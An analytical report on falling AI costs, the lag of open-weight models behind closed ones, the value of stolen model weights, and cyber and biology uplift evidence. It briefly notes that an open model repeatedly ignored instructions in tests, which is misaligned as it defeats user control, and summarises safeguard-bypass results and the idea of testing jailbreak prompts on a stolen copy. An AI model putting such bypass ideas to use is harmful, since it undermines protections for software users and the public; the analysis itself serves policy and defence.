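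In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, at an average of 30 cents per question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents each (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summary). Roodman and Bye call the first model o3, but Epoch AI's release dates suggest it was the smaller o3-mini.

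The price in this example fell 725-fold, whereas at the average rate of 13-fold a year it would have fallen only about 40-fold in the same time. This is partly because r is not constant. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. The rate also varies by subject, from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics.

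Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, reached a lower figure by a different method. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by archived token prices from April 2024 to October 2025. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted this equation to the rest:

log(price) = b₀ + b₁ × (transformed score) + b₂ × t

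The score term holds performance fixed, so b₂ measures the change in price over time, and r = e^(−b₂). Prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on the science and mathematics tests. For software engineering, Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 data points, too few to show that prices fell.

They also tried to separate the effect of better methods on prices from the effects of cheaper chips and stronger competition. Any company can offer an open-weight model to customers, so its price should stay close to what it costs to run. After adjusting for the fall in chip prices, prices among these models still fell about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better methods. As in Roodman's results, newer capabilities got cheaper fastest. Prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of science scores, but 1.7-fold in the lowest.

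Price indices that cover the whole market show much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores and estimated that the price per token at constant capability fell about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives more weight to heavily used models and estimates a fall of about 70 per cent a year.

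| Estimate | What it follows | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark score among the best-value models | 5–10 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Price per token at constant quality, weighted by use | 3.3 |
| Zhu | Price per token at constant capability, across models on sale | 1.7 |

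The first two rows better fit someone who needs one particular capability, because that person can switch to whichever model provides it most cheaply. The last two rows describe prices across a market where many customers pay more for speed, reliability or a familiar supplier.

Zhu's work still suggests caution about the faster estimates. Six of the benchmarks behind his capability scale showed signs that newer models had seen the questions during training. Removing them hardly changed the models' ranking, but it sharply cut the estimated rate of decline under two of his three statistical treatments. A cheap new model that has seen the questions can match an older model's score without matching its ability, which would also exaggerate the fall in Roodman's figures. Zhu found no clear decline in the price per completed task, but his data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier,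 so they cannot test the 13-fold estimate.

Prices can also fall without any change in costs. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's essay, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss. Someone who runs a model on rented chips doesn't get that subsidy.

Most of the decline comes from new models rather than price cuts on old ones. Zhu found that list prices for models already on sale fell only about 7 per cent a year. This suggests that someone with an old copy, stolen or not, would miss most of the savings.

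### How far behind open-weight models are

By Raschka's figures, individual open-weight releases trail closed models by two to six months. The lag ranges from four to ten months in studies that use other tests or average over several models.

The shortest of these is Epoch AI's figure from May 2026. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on the ECI by an average of four months, or 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the closed frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points takes about seven months. The measured lag was probably shorter because the frontier rose unusually fast in early 2026.

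In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

AISI also had the models attack simulated networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders.

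Three months later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on an index of cyber skills, six to seven months behind on that index. The lag was also about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

The longest lags between closed and open models come from benchmarks with private questions. A 2026 comparison used 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, and set score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart. It measured the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each threshold. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

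| What the test measures | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, ECI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Cyber skills, AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber skills, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |

### Why the lags differ

Developers can tune a model to public test questions, or train on them by accident. Developers of both closed and open models do this, but the difference between the public and private results suggests that it raises open models' scores more. If so, the gap between open and closed models in everyday work may be closer to the gap on private tests.

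Private tests may overstate the gap. To keep questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores. Closed developers have also had access to some of the questions in supposedly private benchmarks, which could raise their models' scores. The true lag could therefore be shorter than eight to ten months, even if the figure from public tests is too low.

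AISI matched its open models with closed ones released up to February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI has seen, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict how soon open models will repeat them. Similarly, the threshold method measures a gap only after an open model has caught up, so it cannot yet show how long open models will take to match the newest closed capabilities.

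Even a single model's lag can be uncertain by months. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI at its release on 16 July 2026. The first closed model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, which gives a lag of 4.4 months. But Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Closed models first passed the lower figure in December 2025 and the upper one in April 2026, so the lag could be from about three to seven months. Raschka's figure of 95 days for the same model is near the short end. AISI had not tested Kimi K3 when it published its cyber results, because the weights were not yet public.

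Z.ai's models are closer to the leading models in cyber skills than in general ability. GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 on the ECI in June 2026, almost seven months after Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level, but it was four months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks. It is therefore hard to infer GLM-5.3's general ability from its lag of six to seven months in cyber, or Kimi K3's hacking skill from its general score.

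An open model can also be cheaper than the closed model it catches up with. On tasks that both could solve every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, not the cost of running the models on one's own chips.

Evidence is mixed on whether the lag is growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the performance gap closed briefly in 2024 and reopened in 2025. In the comparison of public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's average lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In cyber skills, however, AISI's range for the lag fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Later ECI figures may not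 be directly comparable with these, because Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in November (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

### Models that fit on one gaming chip

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that run on a single gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Both the small models and the frontier have improved since.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, allows a rough update of the lag behind closed models. It has 35 billion weights, which take up about 17.5 GB at four bits each and so fit in the 32 GB of memory on Nvidia's RTX 5090. It scored 145.0 on the ECI, a level that o3 was the first closed model to pass, almost exactly a year earlier. Given the uncertainty in Qwen's score alone, the lag could be 8 to 16 months, and compressing the weights to four bits may make the model somewhat less capable.

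Qwen's lag of about a year is at the long end of the 2025 range, but that does not show that small models are falling further behind, because the 2025 study used four separate measures instead of the ECI and other small models may have done better than Qwen. Kimi K3, about four months behind at its release, needs a server costing about $400,000, while Qwen runs on a card that cost under $2,500 in 2025.

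## What leaked weights are worth, and for how long

The argument from cheap copying holds only if a copied capability stays valuable. Relative value comes from being level with the frontier, so it fades as other developers advance, even though the copy does not change. Absolute value comes from being able to perform a particular task, such as translating a language or finding a flaw in a program, and it does not fade when better models appear. A model that can write a working attack on a program today will still be able to write it in five years, and the attack will still work if people still use the program and nobody has fixed the flaw.

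For a company that sells access to a model, the model's value depends mostly on how it compares with others, because customers can switch to a better one. Other users may only need an adequate model they can get. According to the technology news site The Stack, Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 after OpenAI's agents attacked its systems, because government restrictions kept it from using Anthropic's newest models.

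### The advantage a leak gives

A leaked model gives its holder an edge over the public only until an equal model is openly available. The length of that advantage is

A = L − s

where L is the capability lag of open-weight models and s is the time between the closed model's release and the theft. If the theft comes before the release, s is negative. The table uses two of the measured lags, the four-month average for general capability and the ten-month upper end on private benchmarks.

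| When the thief takes the weights | Advantage with a four-month lag | Advantage with a ten-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before release | 6 months | 12 months |
| On the day of release | 4 months | 10 months |
| Three months after release | 1 month | 7 months |
| Six months after release | None | 4 months |

Any time the thief spends getting the model to work must be subtracted from these figures. The four-month lag still corresponds to a noticeable difference in ability. Epoch AI compares the average difference to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

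Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. They judge that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A thief who had taken Mythos Preview on the day of its announcement would therefore have had an advantage of about 143 days before the GLM-5.3 weights were due for release.

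That figure assumes the two models are equal. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, matches GLM-5.3 to the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that lag runs from GLM-5.3's release, those models date from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The thief's advantage would then have lasted beyond August.

The advantage used to last longer. On a composite of four benchmarks by Cloutier and colleagues, open models didn't catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, about 17 months after its release. DeepSeek V3 came within about 1.5 points of GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

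### Stealing, waiting or retraining

Suppose a model's final training run cost $100 million, and the cost of reaching the same capability falls sixfold a year.

| Option | Cost of the final run | When the holder gets the model |
|---|---|---|
| Steal it now | None | At once |
| Wait for an equal open model | None | After 4 to 10 months |
| Train an equal model now | $100 million | After the training run |
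| Train an equal model in one year | $17 million | After one year plus the training run |
| Train an equal model in two years | $2.8 million | After two years plus the training run |

Theft saves $100 million only if the thief would otherwise have trained the model immediately. A thief who was willing to wait saves time instead. If using the model is worth $2 million a month, stealing it on release day is worth $8 million with a four-month lag and $20 million with a ten-month lag, before subtracting the costs of the theft and the hardware.

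Retraining makes little sense if an equal open model is on its way. After four months the run would still cost $55 million, and after ten months $22 million. If nobody publishes an equal model, however, a developer has to wait until the price falls to what it can afford:

wait in years = ln(original cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln 6

A developer with $10 million would wait about 15 months, and one with $1 million about 31 months. If the final training run made up the same share of research computing as at OpenAI or MiniMax, research would make the total cost roughly four to ten times larger and add about 9 to 15 months to the wait. A leak would therefore be worth far more to a small developer if there were no open releases.

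### Why leaders can stay ahead while capabilities spread

Falling costs help the leaders too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. The performance p that a developer gets from an investment i is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations and improves with better chips. The function f_a converts those operations into performance and improves with better methods. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

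These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can afford it (the access effect). They also increase the performance a given investment can buy, so large investors can reach capabilities that nobody had before (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues apply the model to large investors, secondary companies and people with little money for computing. They assume at first that each group's investment stays constant, that all of them benefit equally from better chips and methods, and that each can use only models it trains itself. Their curves have no numbers, but the sixfold rate can illustrate them. Suppose reaching some capability costs $100 million today, and the three groups can spend $100 million, $10 million and $100,000. The large investor reaches it now, the secondary company after 15 months, and the individual after nearly four years. By then, the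 large investor's $100 million buys as much effective computing as $100 billion would buy today.

The delay between two groups stays the same if their budgets are constant and grows if the leaders increase their spending. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest investors doubled their spending on training every two years. At that rate, the budgets in the example would differ by a factor of 20 after two years, and the secondary company would be 20 months behind instead of 15. Leaders may also keep their best methods secret.

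When performance on a task has a ceiling, leaders can lose their lead even if they spend far more than anyone else. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a rich developer can hardly do better than a poor one.

The same pattern applies to dangerous capabilities. Large investors usually encounter one first, and may have found a worse one by the time smaller developers reach it. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, use the term "critical period" for the time before many poorer groups can reproduce a capability, when governments and companies can prepare. A leak gives a thief the capability sooner, which leaves them less time to do so.

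### How the model's predictions have fared

Events in 2026 fit the main prediction well. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in general ability and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. By then the frontier had advanced to Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI placed about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills.

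Tests in July showed that access to hacking skills was widening while the leading models kept a clear lead. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. On the 32-step network attack from AISI's earlier tests, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. But GLM-5.2 had reached only step 11, and Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

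The model's simplest form predicts longer delays than researchers have measured. A tenfold difference in budgets and a sixfold yearly gain give a delay of 15 months, but open-weight models trail by four to ten months. Followers learn from published methods and distil the leaders' models, whereas the simplest form assumes they work independently. The informal estimate that the training compute followers need falls 16- to 60-fold a year would give a delay of 7 to 10 months, closer to the measurements.

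Growing investment has not clearly lengthened the delay either. The leaders' spending has risen a great deal, yet the lag AISI measured in cyber ability shrank between 2025 and 2026, while the lag Epoch AI measured in general ability grew by only about a month.

Capabilities have also reached individuals sooner than in the simple model, where individuals get them years after secondary companies. Companies such as Z.ai publish the models they train, so anyone with suitable hardware gets the capability as soon as the weights are out. Pilz and colleagues recognised that publication and theft both let people avoid the cost of training. They discussed publication by large investors such as Meta, but in 2026 followers with much smaller budgets also publish some of the strongest open models.

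### Whether weights are worth stealing

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that thieves would make much money. Anyone who sold access to a stolen model would compete with its original developer, which has more chips and lower costs. If the model had been secret, the developer could release it and undercut the thief. The weights would reveal the model's architecture but few of the methods used to train it.

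A thief could try to sell the weights to a foreign government, perhaps for more than $100 million. Banerjee questions that price because open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier. A government that published stolen weights or sold access to them would also risk getting caught. For example, the developer could train a model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the suspected copy.

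Banerjee makes exceptions for misuse and for unreleased models that speed up AI research. A thief could remove a model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. A country could use a stolen research model to catch up in AI. If the model made the country's research five times faster, as in Banerjee's example, four months of use would produce 20 months of progress, a gain of 16 months, and ten months of use would produce a gain of 40. Rivals could later use an equally capable open model, but the country would keep its earlier progress. These estimates are probably too high for a country with few chips, because faster research needs computing power for both the model and the experiments it proposes.

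Sella Nevo, who directs a centre at RAND, takes theft more seriously. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value when the next generation of models arrives. Nevo said that depends on what the attacker wants them for. Falling behind the frontier matters in economic competition between countries, though a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. For someone who wants to do something terrible, it doesn't matter that the developer has an even better model a few months later.

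Nevo also notes that a thief avoids the cost of training, citing estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, excluding staff and infrastructure. Nevo considers the cost of running a stolen model negligible by comparison. That is reasonable for a few answers, but running a thousand agents takes millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

Banerjee accepts that misuse is a reason to steal weights, and Nevo accepts that their competitive value fades. They disagree mainly about how much a thief gains compared with having no stolen model. An advantage of years was plausible when open models were well over a year behind, and it would be again if developers stopped publishing. As long as strong open models keep appearing, a thief with ordinary commercial aims gains only months, which supports Banerjee.

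Open models also limit Nevo's argument about misuse. If an equally capable open model will appear in four months, stealing the weights lets an attacker act four months sooner. That matters a great deal if defenders are about to block the attack, and less if the attacker can wait.

### Uses that outlast the lag

An outdated model can still be a good base for a new one. The Stack quotes Z.ai on how it made GLM-5.3: "Scaling post-training is all we did." Post-training is the training a developer does after the main run, including reinforcement learning. Z.ai started from GLM-5.2, which in June was months behind the best closed models, and two months later had the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills. Someone with stolen weights could build on them in the same way, given enough chips and skill. The stolen base would lose its advantage once a better model was free to download.

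An attacker can also use a copy to find prompts that defeat the safeguards of a model its developer still runs for customers. The attacker has full access to the copy's internal calculations and can test prompts without the developer noticing. Prompts that work on the copy may also work on the live service, so the copy stays useful as long as customers rely on that model or a close relative.

Banerjee also suggests that a developer might train an internal model on its own confidential documents. A thief could then extract research methods from it, and these might improve later models long after the stolen one was obsolete. One reader of Banerjee's post doubted this because developers probably do not put such secrets in the training data.

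Lawful users of open weights also get a lasting benefit. A developer can change or withdraw a model it hosts, but AISI notes that open weights provide a dependable base that nobody can alter or retire. A hospital or laboratory that has tested one version can keep using it.

### When copies lose value quickly, capabilities spread quickly

Stolen weights lose relative value when other people get equally good models. If others catch up quickly, any single leak matters less, but the same capability will also soon reach many people without a leak. If catching up takes four months, perfect security at the leading developer keeps a capability from the public for only four months.

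The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, believes that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious users, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The article agrees, citing the progress of open-weight models. If that is right, the low resale value of stolen weights gives little reassurance about misuse.

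Open equivalents may also have weaker safeguards than the original. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.ai, but the UK and US institutes likewise found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

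Restricting open releases would lengthen the lag but also make theft more rewarding. For the developer with $10 million in the earlier example, a leak saves four months if someone publishes an equal model after four months, and at least 15 months if nobody does. Governments that persuade developers to stop publishing should therefore expect more determined attempts at theft.

### Dangers that last and flaws that defenders can fix

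The harm a leak adds depends partly on how long defenders need to respond. Suppose attackers can use a capability from the day they get it until defenders fix the weakness it exploits. The table compares stealing the model on its release day with waiting for an open equivalent.

| Time defenders need | Exposure after a theft | Exposure without one, four-month lag | Exposure without one, ten-month lag |
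|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 12 months | 12 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| No defence exists | Permanent | Permanent, from month 4 | Permanent, from month 10 |

Preventing the theft can remove most or all of the exposure if defenders work quickly, but only postpones it if there is no defence. The table does not account for the number of attackers, which may be one if the thief keeps the weights secret but could be thousands after an open release.

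Some biological capabilities may belong in the last row. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable program for predicting toxicity may not find cures for poisons designed with a weaker one. Better models elsewhere would not make the weaker one safe. In its full assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did.

A leak of a specialised biological model may give hardly any advantage. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training an early version of AlphaFold took 10²⁰ FLOP. That would cost roughly $100 to $210 at the rental prices used earlier, though a developer would still need the data and expertise. Delaying access to a model is still useful against dangers that have no direct defence if governments use the time to control what else an attacker needs. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders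 for synthetic DNA.

Software flaws belong in the upper rows, because developers can fix them. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that after Mythos Preview was announced, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, predicted that open-weight models would catch up in finding bugs in about six months. Anthropic says they caught up in about five. In the meantime, selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A leak in April would have given attackers the same tool before most of that work was done.

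In an essay from early autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public evidence of unusual harm. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had warned in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview.

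Lambert was less confident by 30 October, when he published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Researchers had disclosed many critical flaws in widely used software that month, and emergency security teams were under strain. He still expected people to cope, but was no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He also noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

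GLM-5.3's release is a poor test of what an April leak would have done. By then, defenders had been able to use Mythos Preview for almost five months, and GLM-5.3 may be the weaker model. The weeks after its release were quiet, perhaps because the head start worked, because such models are less dangerous than people feared, or because attackers had not yet made much use of them.

The danger doesn't end when a developer writes a fix, because GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) explains that someone could have had files and saved passwords stolen just by loading a malicious page. Defenders therefore have to count the time until users receive the update, and some users never will. Lambert had asked in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*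 which flaws people would never fix, even after months of private access to a model like Mythos. If nobody updates a machine, an old copy of a model stays as useful for attacking it as it was on the day of the leak.

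## Which actors the remaining barriers stop

An old copy of a model is dangerous only if its holder can use it. What the holder needs depends on who they are and whether they want to run one copy, retrain it lightly, run thousands of copies or train a successor.

### What each task costs

Renting a server that can run Kimi K3 costs $36 to $72 an hour. Someone content with a smaller model can buy a machine instead. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* gives a rough guess of $5,000 to $15,000 for hardware that can run a small, fast model from Z.ai's GLM family. Many users need no hardware, because companies host open-weight models and charge by the token. At advertised prices, one 100-million-token attempt at AISI's 32-step network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

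Fine-tuning (light retraining) is also cheap. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on R1's output, as in the earlier example, takes about 560 H100-hours, which cost $800 to $1,700 to rent. A much larger job of 10²³ FLOP costs $100,000 to $210,000.

If the number of chips needed grows in proportion to the number of agents, 10,000 agents using Kimi K3 would need 640 to 8,000 chips. Renting these would cost $2,900 to $72,000 an hour, and buying them would cost $32 million to $400 million. By the earlier estimate, a successor trained with 10²⁶ FLOP costs at least $0.5 billion, including research, although MiniMax spent only $141 million on research computing in a year.

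| Actor | Run one copy | Retrain it lightly | Run 10,000 copies | Train a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Yes: $36–72 an hour, or $5,000–15,000 for a home machine and a smaller model | Yes, for a small model: $800–1,700 | No: at least $2,900 an hour | No: needs a research staff and well over $100 million |
| Criminal or terrorist group | Yes: a rich group could even buy a $400,000 server | Yes: versions without refusals are free to download | For a few days at most: $70,000–1.7 million a day | No: too many chips and experts to gather unnoticed |
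| Mid-sized company | Yes: an ordinary business expense | Yes: $100,000–210,000 for a large job | Only if it earns a lot from them: $25–630 million a year | Rarely: $140 million or more a year for research computing, plus specialists |
| Small state | Yes: one server is enough for a small office | Yes: needs a few good engineers | Yes, if foreign suppliers agree: $32–400 million | Unlikely: needs export licences, researchers and a data centre costing about $1.5 billion |
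| Sanctioned state | Yes: eight chips are easy to smuggle or to rent through a front company | Yes: a few more chips at most | With difficulty: must get 640–8,000 chips past controls | Very unlikely: needs tens of thousands of chips, then newer ones |
| Great power | Yes: negligible cost | Yes: negligible cost | Yes: a small share of its chips | Yes: billions of dollars a year, with chip supply limiting the pace |

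Criminals might avoid paying these prices by hijacking other people's cloud accounts, but the owner would soon notice an extra $70,000 a day in charges.

A company with modest sales can train a successor, as Z.ai has done. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, less than half of the $216 million it spent on research computing in a year. Z.ai therefore depended on investors, who valued it at $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and at about $65 billion by July. Few companies with similar revenue could raise as much money or hire the researchers they would need.

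### One person with one copy

Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox, at about $1,000 per attack, in an experiment designed to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each version of the browser, they gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

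That price excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, or about $17,000 per version, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from nothing would probably pay between $1,000 and $17,000 per version, and a beginner might not get through the preparation. The team also spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Google's Chrome, without success.

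The perfect record against Firefox may not last either. Attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw that was not yet public. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed that flaw on 27 October after the team reported it.

The team paid for a hosted model, so they needed no chips of their own. They described the job as a security exercise, and no provider refused or blocked it. If one had, they could have moved to another provider or rented a server and run the model themselves.

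Until recently, skill was a bigger obstacle than computing. Anthropic considers writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, the step most limited by the shortage of experts. In its tests, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for the flaws behind 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, though it had no Windows source code. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* quotes Anthropic's view that one person can now turn a month's fixes into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Failing on more than half the fixes doesn't limit an attacker much, because an update often contains several fixes and one exploit may be enough.

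According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic cautioned that a real attack campaign takes more than an exploit. The attacker still has to reach victims, avoid detection and use what they steal.

Open-weight models can do part of that work too, but not reliably. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI / CAISI concluded from this that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it access. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, although GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

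A low success rate matters less when attempts are cheap. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Even with Claude Opus, at $85 a run, ten attempts would cost $850. On a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

### The US government's tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 much as a private user might, downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running a compressed version on cloud servers with Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June 2026, but well behind the strongest closed models. On the test with 41 known Chrome flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent.

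GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how CAISI worded a request. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. Its answers to sensitive biology questions were more detailed than those of US models, although CAISI did not check whether they were correct.

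SaferAI, a non-profit, had a similar experience, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

CAISI's tests understate how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2, because CAISI did not test versions retrained to stop refusing requests. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy the model's safeguards are to get around. These discussions are evidence that hackers are interested in misusing the model, but not that they have carried out successful attacks with it.

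### Laboratory skills as a barrier

Someone can exploit a software flaw using only a computer, but making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much AI models help beginners with such work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where nobody taught them the techniques. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

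The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three, which was not a significant difference.

Participants with AI did make more progress along the way. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

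Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

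More chips would not have helped these participants, who could already use the best models of the time throughout their sessions. A real attacker would also face barriers that the trial removed, such as setting up a laboratory, obtaining materials and combining the separate steps into one project. But lack of skill does not stop everyone, since nine beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher.

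Bad advice from the models explains part of the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' chats and lab notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials for assembling DNA. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces of DNA and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve out of 29 is 41 per cent, so the practical work may have been about half the obstacle it first appeared.

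Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made, and think future trials could find a larger benefit from AI. Models already help beginners with biology that needs only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

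However, better test scores do not guarantee better laboratory work. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But access to o3 did not noticeably help participants in the trial finish.

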